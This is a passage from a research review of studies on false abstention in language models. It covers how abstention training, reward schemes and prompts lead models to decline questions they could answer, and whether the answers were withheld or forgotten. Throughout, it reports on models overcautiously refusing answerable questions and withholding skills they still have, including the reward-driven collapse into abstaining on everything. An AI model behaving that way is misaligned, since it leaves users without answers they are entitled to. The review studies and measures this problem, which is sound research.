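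Some of these false abstentions include the right answer, so it was neither forgotten nor withheld. Yang and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it contains a phrase such as "I apologize", "not familiar with" or "however", even if it also gives the answer. Their accuracy figure counts such replies as correct. After plain training, 80 of the model's 1,000 replies to easy questions counted as abstentions, but only 41 of the 1,000 lacked the right answer. At least 39 of the 80 must therefore have included it.

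Accuracy on the easy questions also gives a rough upper limit on the damage from training. The untrained model scored 96.8% with the prompt that allows abstention, and the trained models scored between 95.9% and 96.8% across the four kinds of training. These kinds of training seem to have done very little damage, at least on easy questions.

On MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions, the version trained on all ten samples declined 4.15% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When Yang and colleagues added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 in the training set, the figure rose to 44.61%.

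However, many of those abstentions may have been reasonable. The starting model scored 47.17% on four-option questions, so some of its right answers were presumably guesses. If it guessed blindly whenever it did not know, it knew about 30% of the answers and guessed another 18% correctly. More than a third of its "known" answers would then be lucky guesses, and the model ought to decline those questions. With the same 284 questions, false abstention rose only from 1.03% to 5.30% in the version that states its confidence in words.

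### Underconfidence on questions the model reliably answers

A well-trained model should rarely decline the questions it always gets right, and decline more as its success rate falls. The results show this gradient. With confidence expressed in words, the model declined 3.6% of the easy questions, 10.7% of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly once, and 58.9% of those it had not. Trust-Align's gradient was much shallower. Before training, the 3B model averaged 56.7% on the questions it later attempted and 43.2% on those it later declined, so it declined many questions that were only a little harder than the ones it attempted.

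Cheng and colleagues' model declined 43% of even the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Its true success rate on some of these was below 100%, and it got all ten right by luck, but luck probably doesn't explain most of them. The model is underconfident, meaning that it behaves as if it were less likely to be right than it was.

Measuring confidence separately from the answers makes the problem easier to see. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to output a confidence score before answering, using the share of 20 sampled replies that were correct as the target. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights used only to produce the score, so the answers could not get worse.

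With only 1,000 labelled questions, this training was poor at separating the questions Qwen2.5-7B would answer correctly from those it wouldn't. On the kinds of question used in training, it averaged 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.86 with the full set of more than 560,000 labelled questions. Ni and colleagues suggest that, with the smaller set, the scores given to individual questions mostly stayed close to the model's average accuracy, which ranged from 32% to 60% depending on the dataset. A question that the model always answers correctly would then receive a score well below 1.

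The training objective helps to explain this. Ni and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the model's confidence score and its success rate, so the best score for questions the model cannot distinguish is their average success rate. Suppose it cannot distinguish 50 questions it always gets right from 50 it gets right 60% of the time. The best score for all 100 is 0.8. If a developer has the model abstain whenever its score is below 0.9, it will decline all 100 questions, including the 50 it always gets right. The model has not forgotten any answers, and its confidence is correct on average for the group.

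For the same reason, a model can have a good overall calibration figure and still be underconfident on the questions it is surest about. Ni and colleagues tested two existing methods that soften a model's probabilities, which lowered its confidence on every question. This brought its average confidence close to its accuracy but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their own method first trains the model to predict how consistent its replies are, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and then uses the 1,000 labelled questions. It raised the separation score from 0.73 to 0.84 and cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.15 to 0.05.

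Models that state their confidence may behave differently. Yang and colleagues found that confidence statements can reduce false abstention on easy questions. They checked whether their models abstained or answered correctly, but not whether answers given with "90%" confidence were right nine times in ten, so their results don't show whether the stated confidence is too low.

### Why a count cannot separate suppression from loss

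High rates of false abstention do not require any loss of knowledge. Yang and colleagues told Llama-2-7b-chat, without changing its weights, that it could say it was unable to answer. It then declined 36.63% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, close to the 43% after Cheng and colleagues' training.

In a more recent example, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions on the Minecraft benchmark when it replied directly and 96.0% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. The weights were the same, so the model was already capable of giving at least some of the missing answers, although the reasoning may also have helped it work out new ones.

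These examples show that suppression could produce counts this large, but not that it did so in the fine-tuned models. The breakdown of Trust-Align's lost accuracy doesn't show this either. Most of the lost points were on declined questions, but the breakdown would be the same if the trained model could no longer answer any of those 395 questions. Such a complete loss is unlikely, because the model was 52.2% accurate on the questions it attempted, and all the questions require similar reading of similar passages. This reasoning is weaker for trivia recalled from memory, because a model can forget one fact and still remember another.

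The error rate on attempted questions also can't show whether the model forgot or withheld the answers it declined to give. Cheng and colleagues' 7B model wrongly answered at most 23% of the known questions it attempted, but forgotten answers could be much more common among the questions it declined, since it had learned to abstain when unsure.

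## Why does training on unknown questions spread to known ones?

False abstentions can arise because the model uses the same weights for every question. An update that makes abstention more likely on one question changes the replies to others, especially those the model represents similarly. Most proposed explanations predict that known answers are withheld rather than forgotten, but researchers have rarely checked this by making the abstaining model answer.

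### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues attribute the spread to two kinds of conflict in the training data. One, which they call a static conflict, occurs when two questions that the model represents almost identically have opposite targets. Suppose a model can name the capital of one small country but not that of its neighbour. The training set pairs the first question with an answer and the second with "I don't know". If the model's activations for the two questions barely differ, it will have trouble learning both targets and may abstain on both.

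To see how common this is, they compared the final-layer activations of questions labelled unknown with those of questions labelled known. A substantial share of the unknown questions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with at least one known question, where 1 means that the two activation vectors point in the same direction.

Labels based on correctness make such clashes likely. When two candidate answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in the activations can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The model's certainty changes more smoothly, so Zhu and colleagues keep only the known questions on which the model is most certain and the unknown ones on which it is least certain. For open questions, they measure certainty by how similar ten sampled replies are in meaning. A question that the model always gets wrong in the same way is therefore unlikely to become an abstention example.

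### Labels that go out of date

The other conflict, which Zhu and colleagues call dynamic, arises because fine-tuning changes what the model can answer while the labels stay fixed. To measure this, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a short "rehearsal" on 1,000 questions that it already answered correctly and confidently. Before the rehearsal, the model gave the right option a probability below one half on 5,175 MMLU exam questions. Afterward, that probability was higher on 3,571 of them, or 69%.

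That figure makes the improvement look larger than it is, because it counts any rise, however small. The same rehearsal raised the probability on only 13% of the questions where it started at one half or above. Perhaps the model became less sure of everything, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones. On TriviaQA, where the measure was the share of correct replies out of ten, only 12% of the weak questions improved. Out-of-date labels therefore seem to be a smaller problem for recalling facts.

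An out-of-date label doesn't by itself cause a false abstention, because the model couldn't reliably answer that question before training. Training on the label teaches the model to withhold an answer it has just become able to give, and this affects known questions only if they resemble that one. The remedy is to drop any unknown question whose success rate rises during the rehearsal.

The table shows the results of the two remedies as percentages of all test questions. The percentage of questions declined is 100 minus the percentages answered correctly and incorrectly.

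| Model and test | Outcome | Correctness labels | Certainty filter only | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | right / wrong / declined | 41.3 / 18.3 / 40.4 | 45.2 / 20.5 / 34.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 / 48.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | right / wrong / declined | 45.4 / 13.2 / 41.4 | 49.1 / 18.0 / 32.9 | 43.5 / 10.9 / 45.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | right / wrong / declined | 44.5 / 39.6 / 15.9 | 39.7 / 31.0 / 29.3 | 43.9 / 36.4 / 19.7 |
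| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | right / wrong / declined | 63.9 / 21.6 / 14.5 | 57.5 / 15.3 / 27.2 | 53.3 / 9.6 / 37.1 |

With both remedies, the models declined more questions and gave fewer right answers. Zhu and colleagues made eight comparisons, including some on two further test sets, and right answers fell in seven of them. They still report an improvement, because their score is the share of right answers minus a multiple of the share of wrong ones. The multiple is the starting model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 2 for Llama-3-8B on MMLU. There the score rose from 20.4 to 34.0. Accuracy when answering rose from 75% to 85%, so the model became more selective, but the remedies did not make it less reluctant to answer.

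The certainty filter alone brought back right answers on TriviaQA, along with extra wrong ones, but it had the opposite effect on MMLU. If clashes between similar questions were the main cause of false abstention, removing them should have helped on both benchmarks.

Part of the explanation may simply be that a model can learn to abstain too often from seeing many abstentions. In all these abstention training sets, four out of five examples were abstentions. An and colleagues varied this mix while keeping the training set at 20,000 questions, and found that a larger share of known questions led to more right answers and more wrong ones.

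Both conflicts predict suppression, because they make the model misjudge which questions it can answer but don't train it on false answers. That prediction is an inference, since Zhu and colleagues did not force their models to answer the questions they declined. One of their control runs also points to another kind of damage, in which fine-tuning on answers alone impairs recall, or at least makes the model retrieve the wrong fact. They trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA with reference answers and no abstentions. Its share of right answers fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 33.2% to 38.1%. The prompt in the second test allowed abstention, which could explain some of the missing right answers but not the additional wrong ones.

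### Replacing the labels with an internal signal

An and colleagues label questions using their probe instead of the model's replies. They train the probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and then apply it to the remaining training questions. Questions on the "unknown" side of the probe's boundary get "I don't know" as their target, and those on the "known" side keep their reference answers. The researchers keep only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, which excludes what they call the gray zone, the region near the boundary where known and unknown questions overlap.

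The main score, from 0 to 100, combines how well a model answers known questions with how well it abstains on unknown ones. The table gives TriviaQA results for the version of the probe that reads the end of the question.

| Training set | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from correctness | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Labels from the probe, no filter | 75.7 | 73.3 |
| Labels from the probe, farthest 25% only | 77.1 | 77.6 |

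Changing the source of the labels helped one model and hurt the other, and the filter produced most of the gain. This makes sense because a probe that is unreliable near its boundary may label a question "I don't know" when the model can answer it, or keep a reference answer the model doesn't know. When An and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 25% of questions nearest the boundary, it scored only 73.2.

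A filter based only on the model's answers, not its internals, did almost as well. Keeping only the questions that Qwen3-8B got right or wrong in all ten attempts gave a score of 76.2. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out doubtful questions, however they are identified. Filtering too strictly lowers the score, which fell to 68.1 when only the farthest 6.25% of questions were kept. An and colleagues attribute this drop to having too little data.

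The filter doesn't eliminate false abstention. In one test, An and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer. The starting model was right 71.2% of the time, and the version trained with unfiltered probe labels was right 67.3%. With the filter, accuracy fell to 51.5%, while the share of wrong answers fell from 13.0% to 9.2%. The filtered model declined to answer about 39% of the questions, even though the answer was in the passage.

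If noisy or clashing labels cause the spread, the model should be withholding known answers rather than forgetting them, because such labels teach it the wrong cue for when to abstain. The test with passages fits this prediction, unless the training made the model worse at reading. For facts recalled from memory, withholding is still an inference.

### How wrong answers make abstention look good

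Reinforcement learning can produce false abstentions without any labels of this kind. Wei and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher average reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above one half. But their training method, GRPO, samples a group of replies to the same question and makes each reply more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's average.

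Suppose a group of eight replies contains five wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and three abstentions, each with a reward of 0. The average reward is −0.625, so each abstention is 0.625 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.375 below it. Wei and colleagues also divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.48, which gives +1.29 for an abstention and −0.77 for a wrong answer. Training therefore makes the abstentions more likely, even though their reward is 0.

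One right answer is not enough to reverse this. With one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the average is −0.375, so an abstention is 0.375 above it. In a group of *n* replies with *W* wrong answers and *C* correct ones, an abstention's advantage over the average is (*W* − *C*)/*n* before the division. With these rewards, a group therefore discourages abstention only when its correct answers outnumber its wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe groups with at least one correct answer as discouraging it.

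A model should abstain on a question it usually gets wrong. But the update that teaches it to do so also makes abstention more likely on other questions, and a training set may contain many hard ones. This is why Gao and colleagues attribute the spread to groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common of the groups that affect abstention in their samples.

Their Llama model slid into constant abstention at a batch size of 64, the smallest they tried. Larger batches produced a milder early drop in accuracy. In their main comparison on Natural Questions, the same rewards left Llama abstaining on 54% of questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 83%, so constant abstention is common enough to worry about but not inevitable.

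When a group contains no right answer, it provides no direct training signal about that answer. Training on the group makes particular wrong answers less likely and abstention more likely. This again suggests suppression, though the arithmetic alone can't rule out side effects on stored facts.

### Why learning stops once every reply abstains

If all eight replies abstain, each earns 0, which is also the average. The model then gets no signal from the rewards, even on a question it could answer perfectly.

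Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, analysed how a model gets into this state. They treat the choice to answer as a gate that opens with probability *s* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*), where *v* is a number that training adjusts. If an answer is right with probability *q* and a wrong answer costs λ, the reward pushes *v* with strength

*s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 + λ)*q* − λ].

The part in brackets is the average reward for answering. It is positive for questions the model should answer and negative for the others. If each question had its own *v*, each gate would move in the right direction. But a real model computes all the gates with shared weights. In the paper's simplified model, a single shared term raises or lowers every gate, so hard questions can lower the gates for easy ones too.

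Suppose half the questions have a success rate of 0.9 and the other half have a success rate of 0.2. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only above a success rate of 0.82. An easy question earns 0.45 points on average and a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. Che and colleagues simulated this mix with a model that had a fairly good internal signal of which questions were easy. The best policy would have answered 47% of the questions, but the trained model answered none. If a wrong answer loses only 1 point, answering everything earns 0.1 points per question on average, and the model does not stop answering altogether.

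The factor *s*(1 − *s*) explains why the model gets stuck. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but in this analysis the penalty's pull back toward that model contains the same factor, so it shrinks along with the reward signal.

Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops making mistakes, so a developer who watches only that curve will see steady improvement. Che and colleagues call this pattern the collapse law. Under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time.

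Once answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels out the size of the penalty, because a group of eight will usually contain at most one answer. If that answer is wrong, its advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 100, and if it is right, its advantage is +2.65. Training therefore behaves as if the threshold for answering were one half, whatever the developer intended.

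### A direct test for suppression

Che and colleagues also checked whether a model that abstained still had the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, with a choice between answering and abstaining at the first token of each reply. They then tracked 500 easy questions left out of training.

Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. But when the researchers forced the model to answer, its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97% throughout. They sampled 256 forced answers per question, enough to check individual questions as well as the average. In the three runs, the model's accuracy on 461, 433 and 432 of the 500 questions stayed reliably above the level needed for answering to be better than abstaining.

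The model had almost entirely stopped answering questions it could still get right nearly every time, which is strong evidence of suppression. A further control identified the reward signal from the hard questions as the cause. When Che and colleagues removed that signal and left everything else the same, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000.

The theory also suggests that the answers survive because the model receives almost no updates after the collapse, so little can damage what it knows. This explanation is an inference, and it may not apply to supervised fine-tuning, where abstention examples keep changing the weights even after the model has learned to abstain.

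A single run with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave no answers for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again. Its median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still withheld some answers. Both experiments used training mixtures designed to make answering everything a poor strategy, and a fixed pair of tokens for the choice between answering and abstaining. Neither tested abstentions in free-form language.

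Wei and colleagues' successful training shows that the rewards alone do not determine the outcome. Che and colleagues suggest that those runs avoided collapse partly because the penalty was only 1 and partly because answering may have earned a positive reward on average on the training data. This is plausible when the model has retrieved documents, but less so without them. Before training, Wei and colleagues' Qwen model got 30.6% of the questions in one benchmark right and 48.1% wrong, yet it still answered a third of them after training. If its training questions were similar, something else in the training must have prevented a full collapse.

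### Keeping the model answering during training

One fix is to remove abstention from training. In Che and colleagues' version, the model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. A developer decides afterwards how much confidence an answer needs to be shown. The reward is 2*Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is highest on average when *c* equals the true success rate.

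The 2*Y* is needed because a reward for accurate confidence alone can be higher for a model that is right less often. A model that is right 30% of the time and gives 30% confidence would score 0.79 on average, whereas one that is always wrong and gives 0% confidence would score 1. With the extra reward for being right, improving the answer always raises the average score.

In the smaller model, this training raised the share of questions that passed the confidence threshold from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% and 94% on the same measures. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's activations with a probe, so they did not test whether a model could learn to state it in words.

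Gao and colleagues keep abstention but change its reward from group to group. Correct answers always earn +1 and wrong answers −1, while abstentions earn +1 if no reply in the group is correct and −1 otherwise. In a group with one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, abstaining now earns less than the group's average reward instead of more.

This does not help with the group of five wrong answers and three abstentions, where abstaining still scores higher. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions does not push the model towards abstaining. The second stage uses the changing reward on every question.

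| Training of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on Natural Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Changing reward throughout | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Two stages, before the second stage | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Two stages, complete | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

After the full training, the model gave more right answers than the original model and far fewer wrong ones. But right answers fell by about eight points in the second stage, so the finished model probably still withholds some answers it could give after the first stage. This drop doesn't show up when the finished model is compared only with the original.

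Using the simpler reward on all the questions in the first stage caused the opposite failure. The model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage could not bring abstention back because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

### How large a penalty is too large?

The penalty for a wrong answer sets how cautious the model should be, but a small change near a critical value can have a large effect. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school maths problems. The model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for saying "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the problems and was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that success rate, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

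They trained the model for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of this value.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Success rate needed for answering to pay | Held-out problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 37% | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 (one run) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 (one run) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 (two runs) | 90% | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, the model declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Some of those perfect records were probably luck, but the model also gave up reward by declining problems it could reliably solve. Answering a problem it solves 99% of the time would earn about 0.9 on average, even with this penalty.

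The results by prior success rate also show that the model wasn't judging each problem separately. With a penalty of 2.9, it declined 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the rest. The difference is in the right direction but much too small, since answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the success rate was above 75%. With the lower penalties, the model still answered most of the problems on which it should have abstained, and at 9.4 it abstained on almost everything. The average success rate over the training problems seems to have mattered more than the rate on any one problem.

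The "race" in the title is between the model getting better at the problems and giving up on them. With a penalty of 2.9, answering lost reward on average at first, but within 40 steps the model's accuracy when answering the training problems had risen above 75%, so answering began to gain reward. With a penalty of 9.4, accuracy needed to reach 90% for answering to gain reward, but it reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering.

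Those last answers were more accurate than the model's answers before training, which suggests it was withholding a skill it still had. The model may have been choosing easier problems by then, but accuracy also rose in the low-penalty runs, where it answered almost everything. Bottman and Oblomkov did not report forcing the abstaining models to answer, so withholding is an inference here. Solving a maths problem is also different from recalling a fact.

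They propose starting with lenient rewards and making them stricter once the model has improved enough for answering to remain worthwhile. They tested this on logic puzzles, where the model could either claim that a statement followed from given rules, which always earned some reward, or try to show that it did not. When rewards were strict from the start, the share of false statements that the model correctly rejected fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended between 20% and 47%. When the model was first trained with lenient rewards, the share never fell below 67% under the same strict rewards. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty for wrong answers and raising it later, but they have not tested that schedule on models that can say "I don't know".

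## Do withheld answers come back when the model is asked again or asked differently?

Repeated sampling brings back many withheld solutions to logic puzzles and probably some withheld answers to trivia questions. The main evidence on trivia comes from Cheng and colleagues, who trained a version of Llama-2-7b-chat to abstain and sampled ten replies from it for each TriviaQA test question. A second model then chose one of the ten. The chosen replies were right on 38.37% of all questions, compared with 28.57% for their main fine-tuned model, which gave a single reply by greedy decoding.

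The second model is a reward model, which scores each reply. Cheng and colleagues trained it on ranked pairs of replies, built the same way as the pairs for their preference training. It can only select from the ten replies, so the abstaining model itself had produced a right answer on at least 38.37% of the questions.

The table compares this method with three others from the same experiments. All figures are percentages of the whole question set. The last column covers questions about invented entities, where any answer would be made up.

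| Version of Llama-2-7b-chat | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, unknown and declined | Natural Questions, right | Invented entities, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, told that it may abstain | 37.36 | 29.58 | 19.75 | 91.67 |
| Fine-tuned on all the data, one reply | 28.57 | 46.19 | 15.93 | 98.01 |
| Fine-tuned on half the data, best of ten replies | 38.37 | 40.59 | 20.55 | 98.32 |
| Fine-tuned on half the data, then preference training, one reply | 39.30 | 38.59 | 20.91 | 98.08 |

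Best-of-ten sampling still declined nearly all the questions about invented entities, so the reward model was not simply picking any reply that contained an answer. On TriviaQA, best-of-ten gained 9.8 points over the main fine-tuned model, which had declined known questions amounting to 19.24% of the test set. If all the extra right answers were to those questions, sampling recovered about half of them. The true share is probably lower, because best-of-ten also attempted more of the questions labelled unknown (14.4% of the test set, compared with 8.8%) and must have got some of them right.

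The comparison is also flawed because the sampled model had trained on only half of the data, so it may have abstained less to begin with. Cheng and colleagues don't report a single-reply score for it. Part of the ten-point gain could therefore come from lighter training. A cleaner test would draw many replies from the fully trained model on the known questions it declined, and count its correct answers.

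### Trying again on logic puzzles

*Honesty over Accuracy* contains a cleaner resampling test, though on reasoning problems. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. They used the reward described earlier, with a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. After training, whenever the model abstained, they gave it the same puzzle again, up to 64 times, and kept its first answer.

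With λ = 1, the model solved 77.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt and 92.5% with up to 64 attempts. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, while wrong or unreadable answers rose from 3% to 7%. Resampling therefore replaced 19 points of abstentions with about 15 points of right answers and 4 of wrong or unreadable ones. The recovered answers were about 79% accurate, compared with 96% for first-attempt answers. This is what we would expect if the model withholds its less certain answers first.

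Some puzzles look like clear cases of suppression. The researchers list five examples that a sister model, trained without any penalty, solved in 86% to 100% of attempts. On three of them, the model trained with λ = 10 abstained in 69% to 78% of attempts and was right every time it answered. At those rates, ten attempts would almost always produce the solution. On the other two, it abstained in every attempt, so we can't tell from resampling whether it could still solve them.

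The five are hand-picked, and the sister model is not an earlier version of the abstaining one. Both models learned much of their skill in the same kind of training, since the starting model usually ran out of space before finishing a hard puzzle. So the test shows that a model can have a skill and often abstain instead of using it, which is slightly different from showing that an old skill survived.

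Asking again should work better for puzzles than for facts, because each attempt at a puzzle is a new chain of reasoning, and a model that gets stuck in one may solve the puzzle in the next. Of 44 abstentions that the researchers read, 59% cited time or effort, as in "This is taking too long". On one puzzle, the λ = 10 model followed the same steps as its sister model and gave up one step before the solution. Recalling who wrote a novel involves no such chain of reasoning, so a model that declines once may well decline for the same reason on every attempt.

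Gains were smaller on competition maths. Qwen3.5-4B, trained with a penalty of λ = 1, improved from 87.6% right to 90.3% when given up to 16 attempts. It had abstained 6.1% of the time, so fewer than half of those abstentions became right answers. Many of the others were probably justified. On the 154 problems that this model usually declined, a sister model trained without a penalty was right only 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. Models trained with a harsher penalty withhold much more. With λ = 10, the model usually declined 878 of the 2,538 problems, and the sister model was right on those 75.2% of the time.

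The researchers also trained Qwen3-1.7B on medical exam questions, many of which test recall. With λ = 1, the trained model usually declined 2,020 of 4,183 questions. The sister model got 37.6% of those right, while guessing among four options would give 25%, so the sister model seems to have known about a sixth of the answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports no repeated attempts at these questions by the abstaining model.

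### Changing the instruction

Cheng and colleagues trained a model on ten pooled datasets, one for each threshold, and its caution varies with the prompt. Each question follows the words "Your current knowledge expression confidence level is" and a number. The levels run from 0.1 for the strictest dataset, in which the model answers only if all ten of its original replies were right, to 1.0 for the most lenient, in which one right reply in ten is enough. They added an eleventh dataset, at level 0, in which the model always abstains.

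At each level, the resulting model gave about as many right answers as a separate model trained only on the matching dataset. Raising the number therefore makes the same weights produce more answers, including more right ones. The test questions were not in the training data, so the model can't have learned the extra answers during fine-tuning and must have withheld them at the cautious setting.

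This is good evidence that a fine-tuned model can abstain on a question and still have the answer. However, Cheng and colleagues trained their model to respond to the instruction that changes the threshold. A model trained on a single threshold has had no training on that instruction, so there is no particular reason to expect it to respond.

Even when a model is trained with the instruction, changing the instruction afterwards doesn't always have a large effect on how often it abstains. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained one maths model with the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the prompt and varied at random between 0 and 10. Changing the stated penalty after training moved the model's abstention rate by only 8 points, whereas separate models trained at the two extremes differed by 34 points. The single model behaved much like one trained throughout on the average penalty. One likely reason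 the effect was small is that reinforcement learning leaves the model to discover that the setting matters, while supervised training shows it the right reply for each setting.

At the other extreme, trained abstention can depend entirely on an instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0.1 for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer. In one variant, half of the training prompts included an instruction about abstaining. When the test prompts left it out, the model stopped abstaining. The test questions were unanswerable, though, so the replies it gave instead could not be right.

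Prompts also change how often ordinary models abstain. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models more and less cautious instructions before hard factual questions. In all five models for which they break down the effect, the least cautious instruction led to more right answers than the most cautious one, but a larger share of the models' answers were wrong. On average, the instructions changed the number of abstentions far more than they changed how well a model's tendency to decline a question tracked its chance of getting it wrong, so they seem mainly to have moved the cut-off for answering.

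The idea of recovering an ability by changing the prompt predates most of this work. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that fine-tuning can leave an ability intact but make the model misjudge which task a prompt calls for. When they made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for example by translating them, some abilities that had seemed lost came back. Their cases included reasoning and safety refusals, but not abstention on known facts.

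### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling and colleagues (revised 2026) ran the most detailed study of prompts and abstention. They used 500 logic problems from each of two datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. They then ran the same problems with a third option, "Unknown" (or "Uncertain" on FOLIO), which was never the right answer.

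Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose the new option on 34.5% of the problems. Ling and colleagues tested the models as ordinary assistants and did not train them to abstain, but the makers' instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) may have included some examples of abstention. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

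| Model and problem set | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" | Right answers lost per 100 abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 60 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 56 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 55 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 58 |
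| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 57 |

Ling and colleagues warn that the three models, which a partner company ran on its own machines, performed very differently from the public versions. The exact figures may therefore not apply to the models most people use.

The same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average across four sets of four-option questions, which covered school science, medicine, general exam subjects and logic. Answer format doesn't explain why the two question types differ, because lettering the true-or-false options A, B and C had little effect. The position of the new option doesn't explain it either, since it changed the abstention rate by at most 4.1 points.

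Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option itself triggers the abstentions, whatever it is called. When they replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the random word almost as often. One model explained, "I'll go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty." But the prompt still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined", and "Cerulean" was the only option left that could stand for "undetermined", so it was reasonable for a model to use it that way. The experiment shows that the option's name doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that any extra option would have the same effect.

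### How many of the answers did the models have?

Ling and colleagues then made the models choose between true and false on the problems where they had abstained. The models were right about 66% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing and very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had withheld answers they could have given. As the earlier guessing formula showed, 66% fits a model that can solve about a third of the problems and guesses on the rest.

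Accuracy varied widely around the average, from 52.5% to 83.4% across the six combinations of model and problem set. It was lowest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where it can't be distinguished from guessing. That combination produced about a third of all the abstentions, more than any other, but there is no good evidence that the model was withholding answers it knew.

Besides removing the third option, the rerun showed the models their earlier reasoning and their "Unknown" answer, followed by an instruction to pay more attention and the line "Subjective ability limits should be overcome". With this encouragement and a second attempt, the models may have worked out some of the right answers for the first time.

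The last column of the table gives a check that avoids this problem. If the new option left the models' other answers unchanged, the models were originally right on 55% to 60% of the problems they later declined. Guessing on all of them would have given about 50%. By the same formula, the models could originally solve only 10% to 20% of the declined problems. This estimate rests on a rough assumption, but it suggests that the rerun overstates how many answers the models already had.

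The third option also made the task harder. To choose between true and false, a model only has to decide which is more likely. Once it can also answer "Unknown", it has to find a proof as well. A model that misses the proof and picks "Unknown" has made a logical mistake, but hasn't necessarily withheld an answer.

This may also explain what Ling and colleagues call an introspective gap. They asked the models whether they had picked "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult for them or because the information was insufficient for anyone. The models chose insufficient information in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues interpret this as the models denying an ability they have. But a model that had wrongly concluded that the premises don't determine the answer would give the same reason, since that reason restates "Unknown".

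When Ling and colleagues ran the declined problems three more times, the models abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. If abstention had been equally likely on every problem, that figure would have been 8.2%. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes replies more random, didn't reduce abstention, and in one case raised it by 7.4 points. Asking a few more times would therefore leave most of these abstentions in place, unlike the 64 attempts on Knights and Knaves.

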